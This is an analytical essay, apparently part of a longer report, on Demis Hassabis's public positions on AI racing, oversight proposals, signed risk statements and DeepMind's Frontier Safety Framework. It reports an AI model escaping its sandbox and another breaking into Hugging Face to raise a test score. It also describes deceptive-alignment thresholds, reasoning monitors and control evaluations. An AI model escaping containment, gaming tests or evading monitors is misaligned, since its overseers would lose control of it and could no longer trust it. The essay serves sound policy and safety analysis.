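| Spring 2023 | *Book review* | "This is wartime" | Defending itself |
| April 2025 | CBS | Racing may lead "certain actors" to cut corners | Not named |
| July 2025 | Fridman | Little complaint about competition | Openly a competitor |
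| January 2026 | World Economic Forum | Racing makes safety "much harder" | Shipping faster, in a separate answer |
| January 2026 | Nonzero | Would support a pause if all joined | Only one of many that would have to agree |

Hassabis readily says that Google competes and that competition makes AI less safe, but he rarely says that Google's own speed adds to the danger.

### Whether a conditional promise to pause is believable

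Transformer described the Davos speakers as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side would like both to hold back but does better by going ahead. Suppose two companies are developing AGI, and score the outcomes for one of them as follows:

- both slow down: 3;
- it races while the other slows down: 4;
- both race: 2;
- it slows down while the other races: 1.

If its rival slows down, the company scores 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If its rival races, the company scores 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Both therefore race and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had slowed down. In this situation, a promise to pause if everyone else does is worth little, because a company that breaks it after the others have paused scores 4 instead of 3.

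If racing alone scores only 2.5, because an unsafe AGI would harm the winner too, the company does best by doing whatever its rival does. Economists call this an assurance game, and here a conditional promise can be sincere. If *p* is the probability that the rival will slow down, slowing down scores 1 + 2*p* on average and racing scores 2 + 0.5*p*, so slowing down is better when *p* is more than two-thirds.

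Hassabis's answer to Chang makes sense if he sees himself in an assurance game. He would then mainly need inspections, so that each company could be confident the others had stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, he would also need penalties for cheating. His answer doesn't show which situation Google is in, and his views may differ from those of Alphabet's other executives and shareholders.

Amodei told the same Davos audience that he couldn't slow down because countries such as China were building the technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling China advanced chips, he said, the remaining contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that they could work it out. The *Book review* questions this reasoning about China, pointing out that countries with worse relations have agreed on nuclear weapons,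 and that most of the events in Mallaby's account of how the race began had nothing to do with China.

### From the United Nations to an American standards body

Hassabis's proposals for oversight have become more detailed and less international. In February 2024 he told Patel that AI was too consequential for any one company or industry to govern. He praised the British government's November 2023 AI safety summit. He wanted governments, academics and civil society to discuss how to use the technology, "ideally" at about the level of the United Nations, but didn't say who would enforce any agreement.

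A year later, around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he proposed dividing the work among three bodies. One, modelled on CERN, would carry out the final research towards AGI as an international collaboration. Another would watch for unsafe projects, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. A third, resembling the United Nations, would let many countries decide how to use the systems. He still wanted a CERN-like body for AGI when he spoke to Chang at Davos.

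In April 2026 he also argued that AI's developers were too concentrated in one place. At an event that Fortune (2026) attended, he said they "shouldn't just be from 20 square miles of the U.S." because the technology would affect the entire world.

Three months later he asked the United States to take the lead. On 14 July, Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay on his own website, proposed an American standards body for the most capable models. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that brokerage firms pay for and that supervises them under the eye of a federal agency. The plan would work in stages:

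1. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". It would update the benchmarks as AI improved.
2. Developers would voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release. Tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, deception and attempts to get round safeguards.
3. At first the body would design its tests in consultation with the companies. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.
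4. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", passing them could become a legal condition for releasing a frontier model in the United States, wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were public.
5. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Hassabis wrote in an essay that "we", meaning the field and society as a whole, were in an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" and were not giving themselves the time to deal with the risks. He mentions Google only in the job title in his signature.

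The timing of Hassabis's call had a lot to do with events in June, when the US government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He had spent months explaining his plan to the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories, and wanted the watchdog running by the end of the year. Executives had offered governments a shared standards framework at that summer's G7 meeting. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting it only if governments and civil society helped set the standards and the results were binding.

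### Support and objections

Most of the industry welcomed Hassabis's essay. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Hassabis's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman endorsed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful" (Kahn, *A FINRA for AI?*, 2026). Even David Sacks, a former White House adviser who generally opposed technology regulation, saw merit in it. Amodei wanted a stricter system from the start. He proposed a federal agency, similar to the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Altman preferred an American-led international forum based on the IAEA, a model Hassabis had suggested the year before.

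FINRA's record is a reason for doubt, because the firms it supervises fund it. Kahn reports that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none. A consulting firm using public information found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. A former head of enforcement said the fines were so low that some large firms preferred paying them to following the rules.

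Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise timetable for making them compulsory. Hassabis gives no timetable in his essay and doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough. A company that disliked the results could keep arguing that they weren't yet reliable.

The plan also covers release much better than development. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its sandbox, a closed computing environment, then broke out and posted a result online. A review 30 days before launch could come too late to prevent this kind of accident. It would also miss a model that a company used only internally to build its successor, or one that a government built for its armed forces, so the race to train such systems could continue without slowing.

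It is also unclear why developers outside the United States would accept American approval. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, the only incentive in the plan is access to the American market, and China had recently called for a global AI organisation open to all countries. Market access might be enough for a company with many American customers, but it wouldn't influence one that sold mainly in China.

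### Whether his proposals fit together

The proposals can fit together. An American body could write the first tests, other countries could adopt them, and an international agency could later check that everyone complied. In his essay, Hassabis presents the plan as a "starting point" for shared international standards. His remark about 20 square miles concerned who builds AI and decides what it is for, so a testing body in the United States doesn't directly contradict it, though it would give one government the first say over what is safe enough for everybody.

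The essay has no equivalent of a CERN for AGI beyond a general call to bring "the best minds together". A CERN for AGI would replace competing companies with a joint project, whereas a standards body would leave the companies competing and check what they produced. Hassabis hasn't rejected the CERN idea, which was meant to end the race, but his most practical proposal would let the race continue.

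His condition for slowing AI down also seems to have changed. In January he said a pause would be useless unless the whole world agreed to it. In July he proposed that an American body coordinate a slowdown, although it would have no authority over research in China. He might reply that a slowdown is less drastic than a pause, or that he hoped Chinese developers would join. Either way, he now accepted that a country could usefully prepare to slow AI down before there was a worldwide agreement.

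In October he sounded more wary of regulation. The Paper reports that he told the *Wall Street Journal* that rushing to legislate before people properly understood the technology would almost certainly produce the wrong rules, and that wrong regulation was worse than none. This is a Chinese report of an English interview, so his original words may have been stronger or weaker. He had told Fry something similar in August 2024, saying he preferred to see how the technology developed before deciding on rules.

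The October remark is compatible with the July plan if Hassabis was objecting to detailed laws that would be difficult to revise. Under the plan, tests would start as voluntary, be updated perhaps every three months, and become compulsory only after they had worked. But in July he also wrote that progress was outpacing understanding and that the risks needed "urgent action". If lawmakers must wait until they understand the technology, and competition keeps progress ahead of understanding, they may have to wait until after AGI arrives. He could resolve the conflict by naming a date or level of risk at which imperfect rules would be better than none.

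### Sincere warning or free publicity

Critics say that Hassabis gives up nothing by making warnings like these. Nonzero called his answer to Chang "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expects every competitor to agree to a pause soon. Kahn reports that Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst, called the July plan a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry that would race regardless of the harm. Warnings may also help Google by making Hassabis seem trustworthy and his products powerful. He told Axios that being tested as a frontier developer would be a "prestige kind of asset".

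Hassabis has given several versions of the usual reply, that a careful company that stops alone hands the lead to less careful ones. The history of chatbots supports him. Google held back LaMDA, and Anthropic had also built a chatbot without releasing it, but their restraint didn't prevent a race. OpenAI then rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch, according to the *Book review*.

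The same history shows that a company can survive holding back. Google waited more than two years with a working chatbot, fell behind, and by the end of 2025 had a model that many people thought was as good as any. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had to pause training in 2026 after an AI system broke into the company Hugging Face while trying to improve its score on a cybersecurity test. So a company that delays by weeks or months doesn't necessarily lose the race. The reply is a good argument against stopping indefinitely, but a much weaker one against modest delays.

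It also assumes that Google is more careful than whoever would overtake it. When Google released Bard in 2023 to catch up with OpenAI, it narrowed the difference in caution between the two companies. The more a company relaxes its standards to stay ahead, the less the world benefits from its lead.

Google's conduct while it was ahead is better evidence of Hassabis's intentions than anything he said when it was behind. If he wanted a lead in order to make AI safer, Google should have used some of it to test its models for longer or release them less often. After the success of Gemini 3, he told the Davos audience that Google was shipping faster. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its release date in 2026, reportedly because it performed poorly at coding. A week after he published his essay, Google did limit one new model, which finds and fixes software flaws, to governments and trusted partners, but it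 released two others for general use the same day.

Hassabis lobbied privately for months before publishing a plan that would eventually give outsiders the power to keep Gemini off the American market. This is harder to dismiss as publicity, since a company that only wanted to look responsible could have settled for a speech. But compulsory tests would also restrict competitors that publish their models' weights, and Google can afford the costs more easily than most. His lobbying therefore suggests that he wanted oversight, but it doesn't show that he would accept a disadvantage to get it.

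That same month, employees at several laboratories signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the speed of AI development, according to Fortune (2026). They didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Because the signatories work for rival companies, their agreement makes it more likely that people inside the industry really are worried, although it can't show what their employers would give up.

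The clearest test would be a written promise from Google to slow down on stated terms, including which companies had to join, which abilities would trigger a slowdown and who would check compliance. The critics would have a strong case if Google refused such terms after its main rivals had accepted them. If Google signed first and a rival refused, the argument about less careful competitors would be much more convincing. Google could also submit every frontier model for outside testing 30 days before release without waiting for a law. Its internal records would also help if they showed that managers had postponed launches for safety reasons when a competitor was about to release something similar.

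Hassabis told Fry in 2022 that one sign he was watching for on the way to AGI was a system that produced a truly original idea, such as a new scientific theory that held up. In 2026 he said AI had not yet done this, so he could argue that the time to pause hadn't come. But that July he also wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away", which sounds very close to the period he had in mind for a pause. If an AI system produces such a theory while Google is still competing, he will have to decide whether DeepMind should pause even if nobody else does.

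## Signed statements on AI risk compared with spoken caveats

In May 2023 Hassabis signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In interviews he usually says the risk is uncertain and calls himself a cautious optimist. The statement makes him seem much more alarmed than his interviews do.

### The 2015 letter on research priorities

By 11 January 2015 all three founders of DeepMind had signed an open letter asking for more research on AI safety, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories thought AI might help to end disease and poverty.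 They recommended research on how to avoid "potential pitfalls" and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They named no catastrophe, gave no dates and made no promises about how their own companies would behave.

People with opposite views could therefore sign it. The signatories included Yann LeCun, who later called worries about existential risk "complete B.S.," and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has come to believe that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Hassabis's signature shows that he thought safety research was worth doing, but not how dangerous he thought AI was.

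Hassabis's own words from that year are more informative, and they say much the same as what he had signed. In their Edge essay, also from January 2015, he and his colleagues wrote that everyone should be thinking "very seriously" about safety and ethics, but they also complained of "doomsday images" in the media and said the reality was "not so extreme". At the British Museum that November, he said AGI was many decades away and, according to Bell, called the current problems "much more prosaic". He told the audience that he'd had a long talk with Stephen Hawking, another signatory, who seemed "quite reassured" by DeepMind's approach. This is only Hassabis's account of the conversation.

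### The Asilomar principles and the "meme of fearfulness"

Researchers drew up the 23 Asilomar principles at a conference in California in January 2017. That month, GeekWire reported that more than 800 people had endorsed them, including Hassabis, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are much more specific than the 2015 letter. Under these principles, systems that can improve or copy themselves should be subject to "strict safety and control measures", superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity "rather than one state or organization", and efforts to reduce "catastrophic or existential risks" should be in proportion to the expected impact of those risks.

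Expected impact usually means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If AI had a one in a thousand chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 8 million. Someone who endorses this principle should therefore support a large effort to prevent extinction, even if they think it very unlikely. But the principles include no budgets, deadlines or inspections, so it would be hard to show that a developer had broken one.

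In March 2017 Hassabis told an audience in Cambridge that a "general meme of fearfulness" was driving away reasoned debate. According to International Business Times' *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, which relied on a report in *The Times*, he had rebuked Musk and Bill Gates for their comments on AI. He said it wasn't helpful when people who were brilliant in their own fields discussed something they knew "very little about".

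Musk had endorsed the same principles as Hassabis two months earlier. Hassabis could consistently support strict controls and still dislike the way celebrities talked about AI. In the same talk, he said the real danger was a self-improving "seed" that rewrote its own code without human oversight, the kind of system that would be strictly controlled under the principles. His spoken warning was about as specific as the text he had endorsed, but calmer. It was also much calmer than a 2011 remark by Shane Legg, quoted in the article, that human extinction "will probably occur" and that technology would likely play a part.

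### The extinction statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023, four weeks after Hassabis had said that AGI might be just a few years away. The statement calls for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The organisation's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI as leaders of major laboratories who had signed. Gates, whom Hassabis had criticised six years earlier, also signed.

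The sentence calls reducing the risk of extinction a priority but gives no probability for it. Someone who put the risk at one in a thousand could sign it because that still implies 8 million expected deaths. The sentence also doesn't ask for a law, a research budget or a pause, or name anyone who should act. Hassabis signed under his job title, but his signature placed no obligation on Google.

Google itself has said much less about the subject. In an index of AI companies' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that DeepMind's leaders regularly discussed extreme risks in interviews, while the company's own communications rarely mentioned them. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Sundar Pichai said the biggest risk "could be missing out".

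Hassabis told Mallaby that he had "thought long and hard" about signing the statement and would have liked an extra sentence about AI's benefits, according to a passage quoted in *williamkiely's shortform* on LessWrong. He signed because he thought credible people should oppose the idea that there was no risk. He said nobody knew the probability of a catastrophe or when one might happen, "but it's nonzero".

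Hassabis had LeCun particularly in mind. By his account, LeCun argued that a safe way to build AI exists and that developers will therefore build it that way. Hassabis agreed that there might be a safe way, but said that nobody had found it yet and that even if LeCun did, nothing would stop "half the world building it the wrong way".

### The statements he did not sign

Hassabis refused to sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), mainly because he thought a pause by its signatories alone would be useless. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They quoted the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and said this wasn't happening. Hassabis had endorsed that principle, so he accepted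 one of the letter's premises but rejected its conclusion.

His objection was somewhat unfair to the letter. Its signatories wanted a "public and verifiable" pause that included "all key actors", and wanted governments to impose one if companies couldn't agree quickly. But they didn't explain how to persuade China to join, so his doubts that a pause would work were reasonable.

Three DeepMind researchers did sign the letter, according to The Decoder. Yudkowsky refused because he thought it asked for too little, and he wanted governments to ban the most advanced AI development. Refusing to sign is therefore poor evidence that someone is unconcerned about AI risk.

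The next major statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, and "strong public buy-in". It was public by 22 October 2025, when Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, reported on its unusual mix of supporters.

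Hassabis doesn't appear to have signed the superintelligence statement. The institute's index, published the following month, lists only the 2023 sentence under his name, though it mentions that Zhang Peng, head of the Chinese developer Z.ai, had signed the superintelligence statement. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, urges Hassabis, Musk and Dario Amodei to add their names. Most of his competitors didn't sign either. Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action* listed Altman, Amodei, Musk and Mustafa Suleyman among the notable absentees.

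The lack of a sentence about benefits can't have been the obstacle this time, because the statement's introduction says AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". The ban itself is a more likely obstacle, because by signing, Hassabis would be calling for a ban on something very like DeepMind's main goal. The ban covers systems that greatly outperform all humans at nearly all mental tasks, so in principle it would permit an AGI that only matched the human mind. But his standard for AGI includes discoveries on Einstein's level, which is close to what the statement would prohibit.

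He also seems not to have signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 statement by laboratory employees. Fortune named Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anca Dragan, DeepMind's head of AI safety, among more than 1,200 signatories, and it is unlikely to have left out DeepMind's chief executive if he had signed. He probably agreed with most of the statement, since his plan for an American standards body, published two weeks earlier, also allowed for a slowdown.

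| Date | Statement | Danger it names | What it asks for | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research priorities letter | "Potential pitfalls" | More research | Signed |
| January 2017 | Asilomar principles | Catastrophic or existential risks | Planning, cooperation and strict controls | Signed |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Loss of control of civilisation | A halt of at least six months | Refused |
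| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Human extinction | Global priority | Signed |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Loss of freedom and control, possibly extinction | A ban until two conditions hold | Apparently didn't sign |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | AI progress too fast to manage | Tools for a possible slowdown | Apparently didn't sign |

Hassabis signed calls for the world to study AI's risks or take them seriously, but not the two texts that would have halted some of DeepMind's own work. The severity of the danger doesn't explain the difference, since he signed the sentence about extinction. Commercial interest would explain it, and so would his doubts about partial pauses, although the superintelligence statement doesn't limit its ban to one country or company. He also signed a 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons that did restrict what signatories could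 build, but DeepMind had already ruled out military work.

### What he has said since 2023

In October 2023 Hassabis told *The Guardian* that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as "other major global challenges, like climate change". He drew the comparison to argue for speed, saying that governments had taken too long to respond to climate change and must not repeat that delay with AI. The comparison sounds milder than the one with nuclear war in the statement he had signed five months earlier, because climate change does its damage more gradually.

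He was more reassuring about existing systems in February 2024, when he told Patel they were "not dangerous, in my opinion, but in a few years they might have potential". In a 2025 interview with *TIME*, he compared AI to nuclear energy, saying it could do good but "could also be terribly destructive".

That July, Fridman asked Hassabis for his p(doom), the probability that human civilisation destroys itself. Hassabis said he didn't have a number, because a number would imply "a level of precision that is not there". He called the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible", and found that "pretty sobering". He said the world probably needed ten times as much research into the risks. In the same answer, he imagined AI curing all diseases and helping people travel to the stars.

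Hassabis's reason for refusing to put a number on the risk is only partly convincing. Earlier in the same interview he had given odds on when AGI would arrive and whether it would need new ideas, which are also very uncertain. He might reply that forecasters can extrapolate from years of progress in AI but have no past AI catastrophe to learn from. A chief executive also has a practical reason to be vague. If Hassabis had said 10%, newspapers would have reported that the head of Google's AI unit thought his work had a one in ten chance of ending civilisation.

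Hassabis told Fridman that misuse by criminals or hostile states and loss of control over AI systems were equally important, but would become serious at different times. He named the same two worries to Stebbings in April 2026, according to the transcript on Versolexis. He said the second, keeping AI within its guardrails, concerned "not today's systems, but maybe in a year or two's time". That timeline now looks too long, because by the summer an unreleased OpenAI model had broken out of its closed test environment.

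Stebbings also mentioned a line he thought was Hawking's, that humanity must get AI right because it might not get another chance. Hassabis replied, "I do think that's right," though he had been more dismissive of Hawking's fears in 2015.

### Why the signed sentence sounds starker

Drafting made the 2023 statement blunter by reducing it to the claim that everyone who signed accepted. According to a news report on the website techyes, its organisers cut it to 22 words so that as many people as possible could accept it. Any qualification might have lost them signatures. Hassabis wanted a sentence about benefits, but another signatory might have refused to sign a statement that praised AI.

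Nobody asks a signatory follow-up questions, either. If Hassabis ranked AI with nuclear war in an interview, the interviewer would probably ask how likely a catastrophe is, when it might happen and why he is still building the technology. His answers would include the uncertainty and the benefits that the statement leaves out, as his answer did when Fridman asked him about p(doom).

Signing as part of a group is also safer for a company leader. If Hassabis alone had warned of extinction, customers might have wondered what was wrong with Google's AI. Because Altman and Amodei signed too, the warning applied equally to their products.

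The organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried, so that each of them would also know that the others were. Hassabis told Mallaby that this had worked. If someone cited LeCun to argue that a debate about safety was unnecessary, people could now answer that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Amodei and Hassabis thought it was needed.

The signed sentence therefore conflicts little with his interviews. If the statement had included the sentence he wanted about benefits, it would have been close to what he told Fridman, which was that the stakes are enormous, the probability is unknown and the subject needs far more work.

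### Whether his concern has grown

Hassabis has described the size of the risk in nearly the same words each time. He told both Mallaby and Fridman that it was not zero and that he was cautiously optimistic. He told Fridman that he would be "really worried for humanity" if AI were not coming, given problems such as climate change and ageing. He had said much the same to *The Times Magazine* in 2018.

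His estimate of when the danger will arrive has changed far more. It came forward by about two decades between 2015 and 2024 and has hardly moved since. In 2015 he said the frightening scenarios were "many decades away", which meant 2045 or later. In February 2024 he told Patel "a few years", which pointed to early 2027 if "a few" means three. In April 2026 he said "a year or two", which means 2027 or 2028.

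An earlier date for AGI can make a person more worried about the near future even if AGI itself seems no more dangerous than before. Ignoring the misuse of weaker systems:

chance of catastrophe by 2030 = chance of AGI by 2030 × chance that AGI leads to catastrophe by then

Suppose someone always puts the chance that AGI would cause a catastrophe, if it arrived, at 5%. In 2015 they give AGI a 2% chance of arriving by 2030, so the chance of catastrophe by then is 0.1%. Ten years later they give AGI a 50% chance by 2030, as Hassabis did, and the chance of catastrophe is 25 times higher, at 2.5%. Hassabis has never given figures like these for catastrophe, but the example shows how a steady view of AGI's dangers could produce increasingly urgent warnings.

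This fits his record better than a growing fear of the technology itself. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* reported that in July 2026 he called for "urgent action" during the "precious window before AGI arrives". The second phrase ties the urgency to when AGI arrives. But this defence fails if he privately expected AGI by about 2030 when he spoke at the British Museum.

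Hassabis started with calmer language than Altman and has become more urgent, even though he has had a major commercial product to protect since 2023. Altman's public statements have become less alarmed. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, he said in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but by 2025 he was writing that living through the singularity would feel "manageable".

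### Criticism from both sides

Hassabis's record doesn't fit well with some critics' view that warnings of catastrophe are advertising for a powerful product. He was asking people to take safety seriously in 2015, when DeepMind had no large consumer product. Two months after Gemini's launch, he said that existing systems weren't dangerous, which does little to advertise their power. Google would also presumably mention extinction more often in its publicity if fear of it helped sell chatbots.

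The warnings could still help Google in its dealings with governments, since a company that helps define the danger has a good chance of helping to write the rules. Hassabis told Mallaby that he wanted the 2023 statement to allow a conversation with everyone, "including with governments". But he would have had the same reason to speak to governments if he were simply worried.

LeCun argues that the danger is imaginary. He said in 2024 that before worrying about superintelligence, people needed at least a hint of a design for a system "smarter than a house cat". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, compared the discussion to a moral panic. Meta was giving away the weights of its models and would have suffered from rules based on these fears, so its executives weren't neutral either. LeCun's argument is also weaker now that AI systems have proved famous mathematical conjectures,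 although he could reply that a cat still understands the physical world better.

Other critics think Hassabis is far too mild. The GreaterWrong post argues that there is "not much daylight" between his casual remarks about slowing down and the ban on superintelligence. Its writer adds that company leaders rarely raise the subject, and calls their insistence that coordination could never happen "an awfully convenient belief". That criticism is fair, because the belief lets them carry on. But Hassabis has proposed ways to coordinate, and supporting a pause if everyone joined is a weaker position than supporting a ban that would last until the public agreed to lift it.

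Some of the starkest warnings have come from people who used to work for Hassabis. On 14 September 2026, a former DeepMind employee warned that AI could "kill all humans" and that time to prevent it might be running out (CNA, *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'*, 2026). In October, Alex Turner, a former DeepMind research scientist, put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three (EconoTimes, *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*, 2026). That is about 4% a year if the risk is constant. Turner wanted companies to slow down their largest training runs. People who have left a company can speak more freely than its leaders, but they may also have been the most worried to begin with.

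Hassabis's word "non-negligible" could describe a risk of one in three, which is Turner's estimate, or of 1%. Building AGI in competition with other companies would be hard to defend if the risk were one in three, while his cautious optimism would be easier to understand if it were 1%. If he gave even a wide range, as he does for AGI's arrival, readers could tell whether he and Turner disagree about the danger or only about what to do.

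## Safety undertakings in the 2024 Patel interview and what followed

Hassabis won't put a number on the risk of an AI catastrophe. But when Patel asked in February 2024 how DeepMind would guard against one, he named several precautions, some of them with dates. DeepMind published safety rules about three months later, as he had said it would. Over the next two years it added thresholds for deceptive AI but removed a sentence about pausing development. In 2025 it released a leading model about three weeks before publishing any safety documentation for it.

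### What he told Patel

Later events bear on five of his answers:

- rules: Patel asked whether DeepMind would publish a framework, as two rival laboratories had, under which it would not develop or release models with certain abilities until it had certain safeguards. Hassabis said yes. DeepMind already had such rules internally, he said, and would publish papers on them "in the next few months";
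- tests for deception: he said researchers lacked good enough tests of whether a system could deceive people or smuggle out its own code;
- security: within "three, four, five years" he would want air gaps, which cut computers off from outside networks, to protect the models' weights;
- dangerous abilities: if testers found that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, DeepMind would have to fix the problem before general release;
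- a pause: if a model did something its developers had forbidden and lied about it, they should ideally stop until they understood why.

Only the first undertaking is a plain promise with a deadline. Hassabis described the others as things that DeepMind or the whole field would want or need to do.

Hassabis singled out deception among the dangers. He said that if researchers could be confident a system was showing what it really thought, they could use it to explain itself. A model that hid its abilities could also pass tests for other dangers, such as skill with weapons.

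### How the capability thresholds work

Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced the rules on 17 May in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. The framework depends on "critical capability levels", each of which describes the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way if nobody added safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) listed seven of these levels, covering autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. For example, a model would reach the autonomy level if it could obtain resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself on rented computers.

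DeepMind also sets an alert threshold below each critical level to give itself time to prepare. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60 on some test, and models gain at most 15 points between rounds of testing. The alert should come at 45, because a model with that score could reach 60 before anyone tested it again.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), staff do the following when a model crosses an alert threshold:

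1. They assess how close it is to the critical level, with help from outside experts "as needed".
2. They draw up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. Some protect the weights from theft. Others limit what users can do, for instance by training the model to refuse dangerous requests.
3. They test the safeguards, partly by trying to break them, and estimate the remaining risk.
4. If the model has reached the critical level, they also write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable.
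5. An internal body decides whether Google may release the model.

In step 3, staff may take rivals' models into account. If another company already offers the same ability with weaker safeguards, Google's release adds less risk. This reasoning is reasonable for a single release, but if every company followed it, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

Version 1.0 of the framework listed dangerous abilities and possible safeguards, but DeepMind left the part Patel had asked about, matching the two, for later. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, pointed out that the document was only six pages long. A year after the interview, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) recommended a security level for each misuse threshold.

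### The disappearing promise to stop

DeepMind weakened its commitment to halt development in each of the next two versions of its safety framework. In 2024 it wrote that if a model reached an alert threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further development or release, or take other steps, such as more precise tests. In February 2025 it wrote only that its response "may involve" a hold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published that September, has no such sentence, and neither does version 3.1.

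| Version | Rules on deceptive behaviour | If safeguards aren't ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | None; a subject for future work | DeepMind "would" halt development or release, or take other steps |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Two critical levels, with automated monitoring at the first | A halt is one possible response |
| 3.0, September 2025 | The same two levels, as illustrations only | No explicit halt; release needs internal approval |
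| 3.1, April 2026 | One lower-tier level, with regular risk assessments | No explicit halt; release needs internal approval |

The original promise allowed other steps instead of a halt, so it was never strict. The later versions still let Google block a release. Once a model reaches a critical level, they also require adequate security before Google develops it further, but Google can judge its security adequate if it matches what other companies use for similar models. The safeguards against misuse apply only to release outside Google, so lacking them wouldn't stop Google from training a model further.

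*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced version 3.0, didn't mention the deleted sentence. Perhaps DeepMind thought the rules on acceptable risk made it unnecessary. But it was the closest thing in the framework to the pause Hassabis had described to Patel.

### Tests for deception

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind set two levels for what it called deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that developers can't rule out serious harm to human control. DeepMind's safeguard for this level was a second program that checks the reasoning the model writes out before answering for signs of scheming. A model reaches the second level when this monitoring no longer works. DeepMind had no safeguard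 for that level and was still researching one.

It also described a test of the monitor, which it called a control evaluation. Testers assume that the model is trying to escape control, then check whether the monitor would catch it. This is stricter than checking whether a model usually behaves well, because a deceptive model might behave well only when it expects someone to be watching.

DeepMind then seemed to retreat. Flynn and colleagues said version 3.0 had expanded the framework to deal with AI that might resist correction or shutdown. The new version did extend safety reviews to some large-scale uses of AI inside Google. But its section on misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) was now "illustrative only" and set no rule for how much risk was acceptable.

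In version 3.1, Google DeepMind made the first deception level binding again, with regular assessments that also cover risky uses inside the company. It placed the level in a new, lower tier for "significant" but not "severe" harm, an odd description of the harm from a model that might undermine human control. The second level, at which monitoring fails, no longer appears.

In a review titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI welcomed the new tier but called the definition of the deception level "notably vague". The reviewer couldn't tell which tests would show that a model had reached that level. Version 3.1 also doesn't identify who can block a release. Version 2.0 had at least named the councils that would review response plans.

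DeepMind has done more on the research side. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) sorts the most serious risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. To prevent misalignment, it proposes that developers first try to train the model to be safe, using "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge work too complex for them to check alone. Developers should also monitor the model and restrict its access in case the training fails. In the Patel interview, Hassabis had suggested similar ideas, including specialised AI tools to help scientists analyse a more general system. In the later versions of the framework, DeepMind refers readers to the paper for examples of safeguards.

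### Security for the weights

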